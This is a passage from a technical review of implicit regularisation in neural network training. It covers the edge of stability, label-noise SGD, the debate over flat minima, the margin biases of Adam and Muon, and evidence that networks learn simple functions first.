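The proof assumes that mη is small. With 50,000 examples, minibatches of 100 and a step size of 0.1, mη is 50, so the theorem does not cover typical training. Experiments give some independent support. Smith and colleagues found that adding the penalty explicitly raised test accuracy when the step size was small. *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* (2022) reports that penalising the gradient norm on a small part of each large batch brought test accuracy close to that of SGD, and that the benefit shrank as that part approached the whole batch. Minibatch noise therefore seems to help, though the networks of Neyshabur and colleagues did about as well without it.

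At the edge of stability, the sharpness of the full training loss usually stays below 2/η under SGD. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that Andreyev and Beneventano identified another quantity that settles at 2/η, the batch sharpness, which is the average curvature of a minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient. The paper also offers an explanation of why the full-batch sharpness stays lower. An oscillating loss does not by itself show that SGD has reached the edge of stability, because the loss can oscillate for other reasons (*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, 2026). These results don't transfer directly to optimisers such as Muon, which transform the gradient before each step.

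### Label noise moves the weights along the interpolants

At an interpolant of the squared loss, the gradient of every single example is zero, so minibatch noise disappears and SGD stops. If we add fresh random noise to the labels at each step, SGD never stops. With noise ε on example i, the gradient at an interpolant is −ε∇f(xᵢ; θ), and the weights keep jittering. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved that near zero training error this jitter acts like a penalty on

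Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ; θ)‖²

For squared loss averaged over n examples, this sum is n times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues at the interpolant. Label noise therefore pushes the weights along the set of interpolants towards lower total curvature.

The two-weight model shows this drift. The rule for a² − b² still holds with r − ε in place of the error r, so a² − b² keeps shrinking even after the model fits the example. Starting from the gradient-flow endpoint with η = 0.1 and noise ε = ±0.5, a² − b² halves in roughly 230 steps, and the weights slowly approach (1, 1), the flattest interpolant.

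Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, found the same effect in wide two-layer linear networks that start in the kernel regime. Let wᵢ be the input weights of hidden unit i and aᵢ its output weight. A step on input x with noisy error g changes ‖wᵢ‖² − aᵢ² by

η²g² (aᵢ²‖x‖² − (wᵢ·x)²)

The output weights start much smaller than the input weights, so this change is usually negative, and the input weights shrink until the network leaves the kernel regime. The units then turn towards the true linear function. The time needed to leave the kernel regime is proportional to 1/(η²σ²), where σ is the size of the noise. The proof requires a very wide network, very small steps and Gaussian inputs.

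They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with label noise redrawn at each step, replacing each label with a random wrong one with probability 5%, 10% or 20%. Without weight decay or momentum, this raised test accuracy by about 1.5 points over plain SGD. The gain depends on the noise changing from step to step, because the network can memorise wrong labels that stay the same.

### What stability implies for the learned function

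In a two-layer ReLU network with one input, sharpness also limits the function the network computes. This function is piecewise linear, with one kink for each hidden unit. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* that if the sharpness is at most 2/η, a weighted sum of the changes of slope at the kinks is at most about 1/η − ½, plus terms for the label noise and the error of the fit. Kinks in the middle of the data count most in this sum because they affect the output on many examples, which raises the sharpness. The weighting falls close to zero near the edge, where kinks affect few examples. Larger steps therefore force gradient descent to find smoother functions.

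A network that fits noisy labels exactly needs many sharp kinks. Qiao and colleagues showed that gradient descent cannot converge to such a network, however wide, unless the step size is of order 1/n² or smaller. They also proved that the generalisation gap of stable solutions vanishes as n grows. If the training loss is also below the noise level, the squared distance from the true function falls as n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly the best possible rate. Kernel methods, including networks in the kernel regime, cannot match it. The guarantees hold only strictly inside the range of the training inputs and at weights where the loss is twice differentiable. They did not prove that gradient descent reaches a training loss below the noise level, although it did in their experiments.

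The guarantee becomes very weak in high dimensions. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for inputs spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions, the generalisation gap of stable solutions shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). Even at the faster rate, halving the gap takes 45 times as much data for d = 10 and about 47 million times as much for d = 50. Networks with small weights, which weight decay favours, have a bound of about n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 16 times as much data halves the bound.

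The guarantee weakens because a high-dimensional ball has many directions in which a hyperplane can cut off a few examples near the surface. A hidden unit that is active on only those examples can have large weights without raising the sharpness much. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, and they observed it when they trained a network of 2,048 units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, training reached the edge of stability, but each unit was active on at most about 10% of the data. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the variance of the label noise. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055.

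The result depends on where the inputs lie. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, proved that if the inputs lie in a mixture of m-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever the dimension of the larger space. But if the inputs lie on a sphere, a network can fit any labels perfectly and still meet the stability condition, because a hyperplane can separate each point from all the others. A large step size therefore prevents overfitting only when it is hard to separate small groups of points from the rest with hyperplanes.

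### The case against flatness as the explanation

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that flat minima should generalise well. Small changes to the weights do little harm at a flat minimum, so the weights can be described less precisely and therefore more briefly. According to *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), Keskar and colleagues observed in 2017 that larger batches tended to give sharper minima and higher test error. In a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues in 2020, measures based on sharpness correlated most strongly with generalisation.

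The main theoretical objection comes from Dinh and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that the sharpness of a minimum can be made arbitrarily large without changing the function. In a ReLU network without biases, we can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10, which changes the sharpness but none of the outputs. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute f(x) = x, with sharpness 2 and 100.01. All the runs in the table above also learned f(x) = x, so larger steps led to flatter minima but did not change the test error. Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine test error, though it might still predict it among the minima that training normally reaches.

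Researchers have since designed measures of sharpness that this kind of rescaling does not affect. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) applied two of them, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, to image classifiers trained from matched random seeds. Networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser designed to find flat minima, often ended at sharper minima than networks trained without them, and often generalised better. Among 240 minima on CIFAR-10, flatter minima had smaller generalisation gaps for the unregularised networks, but not for those trained with augmentation and SAM.

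Some of this reversal may come from the measures. The Fisher–Rao norm is computed from loss gradients, which shrink as the cross-entropy loss approaches zero, and unregularised networks usually reach a lower training loss. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that flatter minima generalise better. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) lists two studies from 2023 that also found weak or unreliable correlations, one of them across a range of modern architectures. It proposes a new measure and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. Earlier measures did well on some sets of networks and badly on others, so the new one needs testing on many more sets.

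Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST. The network trained on all 60,000 images also fits the 600 images in the smallest set, so it and the network trained on only those 600 are both minima of the same loss. To measure flatness, Fan and colleagues moved the weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far they could go before the loss on the 600 images exceeded 0.1. The network trained on 600 images had a much larger low-loss region than the one trained on all 60,000, but much worse test accuracy. The result was the same on CIFAR-10, but on two smaller tasks the network trained on less data sometimes had the smaller region.

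Flatness did identify bad minima that came from training on wrong labels. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training set, the networks still fitted the original images, but they generalised worse and their low-loss regions were smaller. Adding as few as 3% wrongly labelled images usually made a noticeable difference. Flatness can therefore help explain why ordinary training avoids solutions that memorise wrong labels. It cannot explain why more data gives better networks, because the network trained on all of MNIST gets its accuracy from 59,400 images that have no effect on the loss for the other 600.

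## How Adam and Muon change the solution

Most of the results so far concern gradient descent and SGD, but developers train nearly all large language models with other optimisers, usually Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2015). Muon (Jordan et al., 2024) has spread quickly because it trains faster, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 model (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026, *To Use or not to Use Muon*). Both optimisers transform the gradient before each step, which can change which interpolant training reaches.

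### The two update rules

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of its gradient g and one of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and v the last thousand or so. The constant ε, typically 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. The full algorithm also corrects for both averages starting at zero. If a weight's gradient is 5 at every step, m and √v both settle at 5, and the weight moves by η. If the gradient is 0.005 at every step, the weight still moves by η. With steady gradients, Adam therefore behaves like sign descent.

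For each weight matrix, Muon averages the gradient over recent steps, writes the average as UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition), and moves the weights by −ηUVᵀ. This keeps the average's singular directions but replaces every non-zero singular value with 1, so the weights move equally far in directions with singular values 2 and 0.01. An exact decomposition at every step would be too slow, so the software approximates UVᵀ by applying a matrix polynomial a few times, which pushes the singular values towards 1.

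### Steepest descent and its norms

Both rules are close to forms of steepest descent, so each corresponds to a norm. For a gradient g, the steepest step of length 1 is the u that minimises u·g. With the Euclidean norm, this step points along −g. With the ℓ∞ norm, a step may change every weight by up to 1, so the steepest step is −sign(g). With the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value, the steepest step is −UVᵀ.

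The choice of norm also determines which margin training favours. Tsilivis and colleagues proved in 2025 that when steepest descent trains a homogeneous network with tiny steps, the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions for maximising the margin in the algorithm's own norm. Gradient descent favours a large ℓ2 margin in the same sense.

| Optimiser | Norm | Margin favoured |
|---|---|---|
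| Gradient descent | ℓ2 (Euclidean length of all weights) | ℓ2 |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 (sum of absolute weights) | ℓ1 |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ (largest absolute weight) | ℓ∞ |
| Adam | approximately ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, if the step size decays fast enough |
| Muon with exact UVᵀ | largest spectral norm of any weight matrix | spectral, if the step size decays fast enough |

These margins can lead to different predictions. Suppose a linear classifier has a two-by-two weight matrix W, and its score is the sum of the products of matching entries of W and the input. Its only training example has label +1 and an input with diagonal entries 2 and 1 and zeros elsewhere. Among the weights that give this example a score of 1, those with the smallest Euclidean norm have diagonal entries (0.4, 0.2), and those with the smallest spectral norm have (⅓, ⅓). On a new input with diagonal entries 2 and −3 and zeros elsewhere,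 the two classifiers score 0.2 and −0.33, so they assign it to different classes.

### Margins when the step size decays fast

Adam and Muon use momentum, so they act on averages of past gradients rather than on the current gradient alone. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that this difference disappears late in training if the step size shrinks fast enough. For a network of order L, the step size must shrink faster than t^(1/L − 1), but slowly enough that the total distance the weights can travel is unlimited. A step size proportional to 1/t meets both requirements for every L above 1. Under these conditions, the direction that Adam approaches satisfies the KKT conditions for the ℓ∞ margin, and the direction that Muon approaches satisfies those for the spectral margin.

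The threshold comes from how fast the scores can grow. With a step size proportional to t^α, the weights can grow like t^(1+α), and the scores like t^(L(1+α)). If L(1 + α) is below 1, the scores change less and less from one step to the next, so the gradient, which depends exponentially on the scores, barely changes over the window that momentum averages. For weights with a significant share of the gradient, m is then nearly g and √v is nearly |g|, so Adam's step is nearly sign(g). This is enough for the proof.

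Many training runs use Muon for the weight matrices and Adam for the remaining parameters. Gronich and Vardi showed that this combination favours a large margin in a hybrid norm, the larger of the two optimisers' norms after weighting by the ratio of their step sizes.

The theorems assume that the direction of the weights converges, that the margin stays positive and that the network is smooth. They also leave out Adam's constant ε. If ε is kept, it eventually exceeds √v as the gradients vanish, and Adam turns into a form of gradient descent. Wang and colleagues proved in 2021 that Adam then favours the ℓ2 margin. Gronich and Vardi omit ε because it is normally negligible throughout a real training run.

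The theory was tested on networks with one hidden layer, trained to separate even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images. The step size was proportional to t^(−0.8), and training continued until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum reached the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon reached the largest spectral margin. The same ranking appeared with ReLU units, although the proof does not cover them.

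### Adam with constant or slowly decaying steps

Practitioners often keep the step size constant or reduce it slowly. *Watch Your Step* shows that Adam on deep linear networks has no fixed regulariser of the usual kind when α is above 1/L − ½. This range includes a constant step size for any network with three or more layers.

The cause is that v shrinks slowly, by at most a factor of β₂ per step. When the step size does not shrink fast enough, weights moving at full speed would make the scores grow faster than linearly and the gradient shrink faster than exponentially. But if the gradient fell much faster than √v, the ratio m/√v would drop towards zero and the weights would almost stop. The two effects balance when the loss is multiplied by about √β₂ at each step. With β₂ = 0.999, the loss falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 2,000 steps, whatever the step-size schedule.

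Above the threshold 1/L − ½, the late gradients shrink so quickly that they add almost nothing to v. Each weight's v then decays from a level ωⱼ that earlier gradients set for good. Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum in which every weight has its own fixed step-size multiplier, proportional to 1/√ωⱼ. Its limiting directions meet the KKT conditions for a margin in a weighted Euclidean norm,

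Σⱼ √ωⱼ wⱼ²

Since the multipliers depend on the early gradients, this norm differs from run to run.

Call a function R of the weights a regulariser for Adam if, on every dataset, the limit of training meets the KKT conditions for minimising R while keeping every score at 1 or above. Gronich and Vardi constructed datasets of two examples on which Adam can reach any point on a surface of solutions, depending only on the initial weights. The KKT conditions then require R to have zero slope along the surface, so R is constant there. By varying the dataset, they extended this to all weights. Every regulariser for linear networks with one unit per layer is therefore constant, so it cannot distinguish one solution from another. For wider linear networks the proof covers only convex functions, but this is enough to rule out the square of every norm.

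Between the two thresholds, they proved an ℓ∞ bias only under the assumption that the gradient settles into a direction with no zero entries. Experiments on a three-layer ReLU network, for which the thresholds are α = −0.67 and α = −0.17, matched all three cases. The network was trained on 1,024 MNIST images. The schedule t^(−0.7) gave the largest ℓ∞ margin, schedules with α = −0.5 and −0.3 gave intermediate ones, and nearly constant steps gave small margins that fell as training continued. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸ and standard initial weights, the ordering stayed the same until the end of the runs.

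### When Muon loses its spectral bias

The result for Muon assumes that each step uses the exact matrix UVᵀ. Standard software divides the averaged gradient G by its Frobenius norm (the Euclidean length of all its entries) plus a constant ε of 10⁻⁷, then applies five rounds of the polynomial

p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

to the singular values. In October 2026, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that in linear classification this version ends at the same direction as gradient descent, the one with the largest margin in the Frobenius norm.

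As the loss falls, G eventually becomes much smaller than ε, so dividing G by its norm plus ε no longer brings its norm up to about 1. The singular values that enter the polynomial are then tiny, and each round multiplies them by about 3.4445. Five rounds multiply them by about 485, so the step is roughly (485/ε)G, which is an ordinary gradient step. The deviations from gradient descent add up to a finite amount while the weights grow without limit, so the weights have the same limiting direction as under gradient descent.

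Removing ε does not restore the spectral bias. In the two-by-two example above, the ratio between the diagonal entries is 1 for the spectral solution and 2 for the Frobenius solution. With ε = 0, five rounds of the polynomial give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, so the training example's weaker entry receives the larger weight. A simpler cubic polynomial does restore the spectral margin if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of training time. The published formula requires 35 rounds at step 1,000 and 69 at step 1,000,000, instead of five.

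The theorem probably has little relevance to ordinary training runs. With the default settings, the step becomes proportional to the gradient only once the gradient's norm is well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Until then, the polynomial raises small singular values relative to large ones. For the logistic loss and inputs of norm 1, the proof also requires a step size below about 10⁻⁹, although its condition for the exponential loss is much milder. Muon's behaviour early in training is therefore likely to matter more in practice than its behaviour in the limit.

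### Spectral descent finishes the weak pattern first

The two-layer linear network that showed gradient descent learning strong patterns before weak ones also shows what Muon does early on. As before, a pattern of strength λ has weights a and b, which start equal, and θ = ab is the strength learned so far. Each pattern contributes one singular value to each layer's gradient. Spectral descent, which is Muon without momentum, replaces all of these singular values by 1. All weights therefore grow at the same speed until their pattern is complete:

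da/dt = db/dt = sign(λ − ab)

Since a = b = √θ, the product rule gives dθ/dt = 2√θ sign(λ − θ). Measuring time in units half as long removes the 2, as it did for gradient descent:

dθ/dt = √θ · sign(λ − θ)

This is the form that Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, derive. It means that √θ rises at a constant speed of ½. The solution is θ(t) = (√θ₀ + t/2)² until θ reaches λ, which happens at t = 2(√λ − √θ₀). With the same patterns as before, λ = 4 and λ = 1, and both starting at 0.001:

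| Time t | Strong pattern (λ = 4) | Weak pattern (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 1.9 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 2.35 | 1 |
| 3.9 | 3.93 | 1 |

Spectral descent finishes learning the weak pattern at t ≈ 1.9, when it has learned only a quarter of the strong one, and finishes the strong one at t ≈ 3.9. Gradient descent learned them in the opposite order. Only the order can be compared, not the times, because a unit of time means different things under the two rules. If spectral descent stops before t ≈ 1.9, the two patterns have equal strength, so the fit is not close to rank one.

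Spectral descent also has no long plateau at the start. Reducing the starting value from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ delays the weak pattern by only 0.06 units of time. This helps explain why Muon is fast, as it does not slow down near the saddle points that delay gradient descent.

Dragutinović and colleagues found the same contrast in a simplified attention model without softmax, whose parallel attention heads each learn one direction in the data. The heads grew one at a time under gradient flow, with a plateau before each, whereas under spectral descent they all grew at the same rate from the start.

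### When learning everything at once hurts

Whether it is better to learn the strongest pattern first depends on whether that pattern carries over to new data. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this by adding one bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that depends on the digit, so that either the pixel or the digit's shape gives the label. They then trained a small convolutional network on these images with SGD or Muon and tested it on digits without the pixel.

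With the pixel at its default intensity, SGD reached higher peak accuracy on ordinary digits because it relied on the shape alone for longer, while Muon began to use the pixel earlier. When the two clues conflicted, as with an image of a 3 that had the pixel for a 2, the SGD-trained network mostly followed the shape by the end of training, and the Muon-trained network mostly followed the pixel. Muon gained the advantage as the pixel's intensity increased. A bright enough pixel becomes the stronger pattern, so SGD learns it first, while Muon still learns the shape alongside it. Earlier studies had concluded that Adam and Muon cope better than SGD with misleading clues, but this experiment suggests that this depends on how strong the clue is.

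The comparison uses each network's peak accuracy on digits without the pixel. Finding that peak requires such images, so someone with only the training data would not know when to stop training.

The second experiment tested whether a network finds a structure that its training examples share. Seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in their own way, and each of seven output channels had to produce the same fixed vector for each number. All sources and channels shared one hidden layer of a linear network, with 64 inputs and 64 outputs. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source-channel pairs. The network could learn one rule for all pairs or memorise the 14 pairs separately.

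Both SGD and spectral descent fitted the 14 training pairs perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD gave the right outputs for the 35 unseen pairs. Its hidden layer had an approximate rank of 4, which matches the four numbers, while spectral descent produced a much higher effective rank. Under gradient descent, a connection that serves many pairs receives a gradient from all of them, so it grows faster than connections that serve one pair, and it fits the data before they can. Spectral descent equalises the growth rates and removes this advantage.

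A similar result for a transformer depended on details of the setup. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small attention-only transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and tested it on steps of −2. SGD handled the new step size nearly as well as the step of 2, but Muon, Adam and AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) did not. However, SGD also failed when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation, added fully connected layers or reduced the rank of the heads. Standard language models use the first three, so the experiment gives little reason to expect SGD to find better rules in those models.

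### Small batches can restore the order

If learning strong patterns first helps networks generalise, Muon's success needs an explanation. Jacobs and Burkholz argue that the parallel learning described above is a feature of full-batch training, and that minibatch noise undoes it.

Consider one pattern with remaining error λ − θ, and suppose that minibatches add noise of standard deviation s to it. If the error is a tenth of s, the sign of the noisy value is right only 54% of the time, so the average step is 0.08 of a full one. If the error is a fifth of s, the sign is right 58% of the time and the average step is 0.16. Doubling the error doubles the average step, just as in gradient descent. With Gaussian noise whose variance is proportional to the loss, and after a change of time scale, the average dynamics are approximately

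dθ/dt = √θ (λ − θ)

Larger patterns now grow faster again, though the separation is weaker than under gradient descent. When the strong pattern in the example is half learned, the weak one is at 0.19, compared with 0.008 under gradient descent. Without noise, spectral descent would already have fully learned the weak pattern. More layers increase the separation, because with L layers the factor √θ becomes θ^(1−1/L), which approaches the two-layer gradient descent rule as L grows. The argument also holds for noise with infinite variance, because the sign function limits the effect of any single extreme value.

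Even with noise, the final solutions differ from those of gradient descent. Jacobs and Burkholz showed that, in a diagonal linear network with L layers initialised near zero, noisy sign descent is biased towards solutions with a small ℓp norm, where p = 1 + 1/L. This gives p = 1.5 for two layers, and p approaches 1 as depth increases. Gradient descent is biased towards a small ℓ1 norm at every depth. In a test with 20 layers and a true function that used only a few inputs, full-batch sign descent reached a low training loss with a dense and wrong solution, while sign descent with small batches or added noise recovered the right one.

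The evidence from larger models is mixed. A small vision transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon had a lower effective rank with smaller batches at every step size tested. The effective rank of the matrices that compute attention scores rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest, and larger batches tended to lower validation accuracy. For a language model with 162 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens of web text, a batch four times as large raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or by 0.3% when the step size grew with the batch. These differences are larger than the variation between runs but too small to suggest a change in how the model learns. The rank at the end of training also does not show the order in which the model learned its features.

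Muon did poorly in the digit-and-pixel task even though Dragutinović and colleagues used batches of only 64 images. The theory applies only when the noise is large compared with the gradient, and a clue that appears in every image may make the gradient too consistent for that.

### Equal test loss, different functions

Different optimisers can also produce different functions with almost the same test loss. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast the next day's volatility for S&P 500 stocks. They combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned each combination separately and trained it 13 times. The average test errors all lay between 0.5747 and 0.5905. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only 7 of the 66 pairwise differences were statistically significant.

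They then measured how much the forecasts differed on 564,795 held-out observations. To rule out chance, they trained each architecture with all three optimisers from the same initial weights and data order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the forecasts of two optimisers differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as those of repeated runs with one optimiser. The exception was Adam against Muon on the transformer. Forecasts from different optimisers differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

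A recurrent network trained with Adam put most weight on recent days, while one trained with Muon gave considerable weight to a band of days further back. The researchers used the forecasts to rank stocks and build portfolios. Portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns before costs differed by up to 58% in the amount of trading.

Such differences are easier to find in stock volatility data. A simple linear model, with an error of 0.5671, did better than every network, which suggests that networks can learn little more from the data than a linear model can, and that the data leave much of a network's function undetermined. In vision and language, the choice of optimiser often affects the test score itself. Cortesi and colleagues cite Wilson and colleagues' 2017 comparison of SGD with adaptive methods such as Adam to support the point that networks with similar training loss can differ substantially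 in how well they do on new data.

### Choosing an optimiser for its solutions

Because of such differences, *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing optimisers to produce solutions with particular properties, even if training becomes slower. Researchers mostly judge optimisers by speed, a habit that comes from convex problems, where every good method reaches the same minimum. In a neural network, the architecture determines which functions are possible, but the optimiser affects which of them training can reach.

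Their first example is forgetting, which they tested by training small networks on three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with its pixels in a different order. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, kept more of their accuracy on the earlier versions than networks trained with SGD or AdamW. Their internal features also had a lower effective rank, which may have left more room for later tasks. In a second test, a network learned the digits two at a time. With Adam it was accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on the earlier pairs.

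This seems to conflict with the routing experiment, where spectral descent, which is Shampoo without its averaging over past steps, gave a higher effective rank than SGD. But one experiment measured the rank of the features and the other the rank of a weight matrix, and Shampoo's averaging may also matter. Even so, the two experiments show that a single result about rank is a poor basis for choosing an optimiser. The MNIST networks were also very small, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to new methods.

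The second example is sparsity, where most weights in the solution are near zero. Multiplying each weight's gradient by |w|^β, with β above 0, slows down small weights, so training relies on the few that are already large. This is an optimiser version of Powerpropagation, an earlier method that instead replaces each weight in the network with a power of a new parameter. For β = 1 and very small steps, the rule is equivalent to training a network with squared weights, as in the diagonal linear network, where training from near zero favours solutions with a small ℓ1 norm.

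That equivalence supports an objection that Pascanu and colleagues raise themselves, that changing how the network uses its weights might achieve whatever an optimiser can. They accept this but argue that the optimiser is sometimes easier to change. Someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model usually cannot alter its architecture but can still choose how to train it. A second objection is that researchers should let a system learn from data instead of building biases into it. Pascanu and colleagues reply that every optimiser already introduces biases, so it is better to know what they are. For Adam and Muon, that knowledge is still limited. The theorems identify which margin each one favours under certain step-size schedules, but Gronich and Vardi list as an open question when deliberately choosing an optimiser would improve performance on new data.

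## Evidence that training finds simple functions

Many explanations of why large networks perform well on new data rely on the claim that training favours simple functions. This can mean that a network learns simple patterns before complex ones, or that the function it computes at the end of training is simple. Neither claim implies the other. For example, a network could learn simple patterns first and then add many complex ones. Researchers also measure simplicity in several ways, which do not always agree.

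### Measures of simplicity

| Measure | How researchers compute it |
|---|---|
| Low frequency | Write the function as a sum of waves (its Fourier transform) and record the size of each wave |
| Low rank | Count the non-zero singular values of a matrix of weights or features, or use a continuous version of the count |
| Closeness to a linear model | Find how much of the network's success on the labels a linear classifier accounts for |
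| Short description | Estimate, usually with a compression algorithm, the length of the shortest program for the function in a fixed language |
| Few linear pieces | Count the straight pieces in the simplest decision boundary that classifies as well as possible |

A function can be simple in frequency but not in description length, or the reverse. The rule that labels a number x by the sign of sin(1000x) has a short description but a high frequency, and the label switches 318 times between x = 0 and x = 1. A smooth curve through 100 arbitrary heights has only low frequencies, but describing it takes about 100 numbers. Description length also depends on the encoding. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that for any encoding that makes a function's description short, another makes it long.

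### Low frequencies come first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer to fit a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 equally spaced points. Full-batch gradient descent fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. Part of their explanation is that high-frequency waves need steep slopes. The product of the layers' spectral norms limits how steep a ReLU network can be, and these norms grow only gradually during training.

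In the kernel regime, the order in which a network learns frequencies follows from linear regression. The error shrinks fastest along the kernel's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which correspond to low frequencies. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) found that the time a very wide two-layer network takes to learn a wave grows as the square of the wave's frequency, so a wave of frequency 50 takes about 100 times as long as one of frequency 5. Without bias terms, such a network cannot represent some low-frequency functions.

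*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports the same order under quasi-Newton methods, which use estimates of the loss's curvature. The order is therefore not specific to gradient descent. It is a disadvantage when a network has to solve a differential equation whose solution contains both low and high frequencies.

A function's frequency can differ depending on whether it is measured along the curve or surface containing the inputs or across the whole input space. Suppose the inputs lie on a curve that zigzags across a straight line, and each point is labelled by which side of the line it is on. The label changes rapidly along the curve, but a linear classifier fits it. Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn high frequencies along a curve or surface more easily when its shape is complicated.

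### Early predictions match a linear classifier

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the label. The mutual information I(F; Y) measures how much knowing F reduces uncertainty about Y, and I(F; Y | L) measures how much F still helps once L is known. The part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains is

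μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

"SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity" (Kalimeris et al., 2019) trains networks with plain SGD on two-class tasks and computes μ / I(F; Y) at the step where the network first does as well as a linear classifier. Here I(F; Y) is the mutual information between the network's predictions and the labels, and μ is the part of it that the linear classifier accounts for. As a control, the paper replaces the linear classifier with one that carries the same information about the labels but makes its mistakes at random.

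| Task | Accuracy of best linear classifier | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals against objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first five classes against last five | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic sinusoid, 100 dimensions | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The shares are well above the controls, but they leave 20% to 26% unexplained, so the paper's phrase "almost all" is too strong. The third row is also biased in favour of the hypothesis, because there the researchers fitted the linear classifier to the network's own predictions. The measure covers only inputs like the training data. In a small example, the network agreed with a linear classifier on the data, but its decision boundary was far from straight elsewhere.

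### Low-order statistics come first

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) examines which features of the data a network uses. The lowest-order statistics of a class of images are the average value of each pixel and the covariances between pairs of pixels. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

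Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) built three imitations of the CIFAR-10 training set. The first drew each class from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real class and no other structure. The second came from a set of generative adversarial networks (GANs), and the third from a diffusion model, which produced more realistic images. They trained a ResNet18 on each imitation from the same initial weights and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images. The network trained on Gaussian images matched the test accuracy of one trained on real images for about the first 50 steps, or about an eighth of a pass through the data. The match lasted about 1,000 steps with the GAN images and 2,000 with the diffusion model's.

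The same order appeared in a vision transformer and in a ResNet18 that had already learned ImageNet, so it does not depend on small random initial weights. The evidence is weaker beyond the Gaussian stage. No distribution can have the correct statistics up to third order, for example, and no higher-order ones, so the two generated datasets only approximate a sequence that adds one order at a time. Two networks with equal test accuracy may also use different information.

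This measure can conflict with closeness to a linear model, as it does for a single unit trained on two classes. The unit's weights first point along the difference between the class averages, then adjust for the covariances, and finally for fourth-order statistics. The function gets no more complex as the weights come to depend on more complex statistics, because its decision boundary is a straight line throughout.

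### Language models

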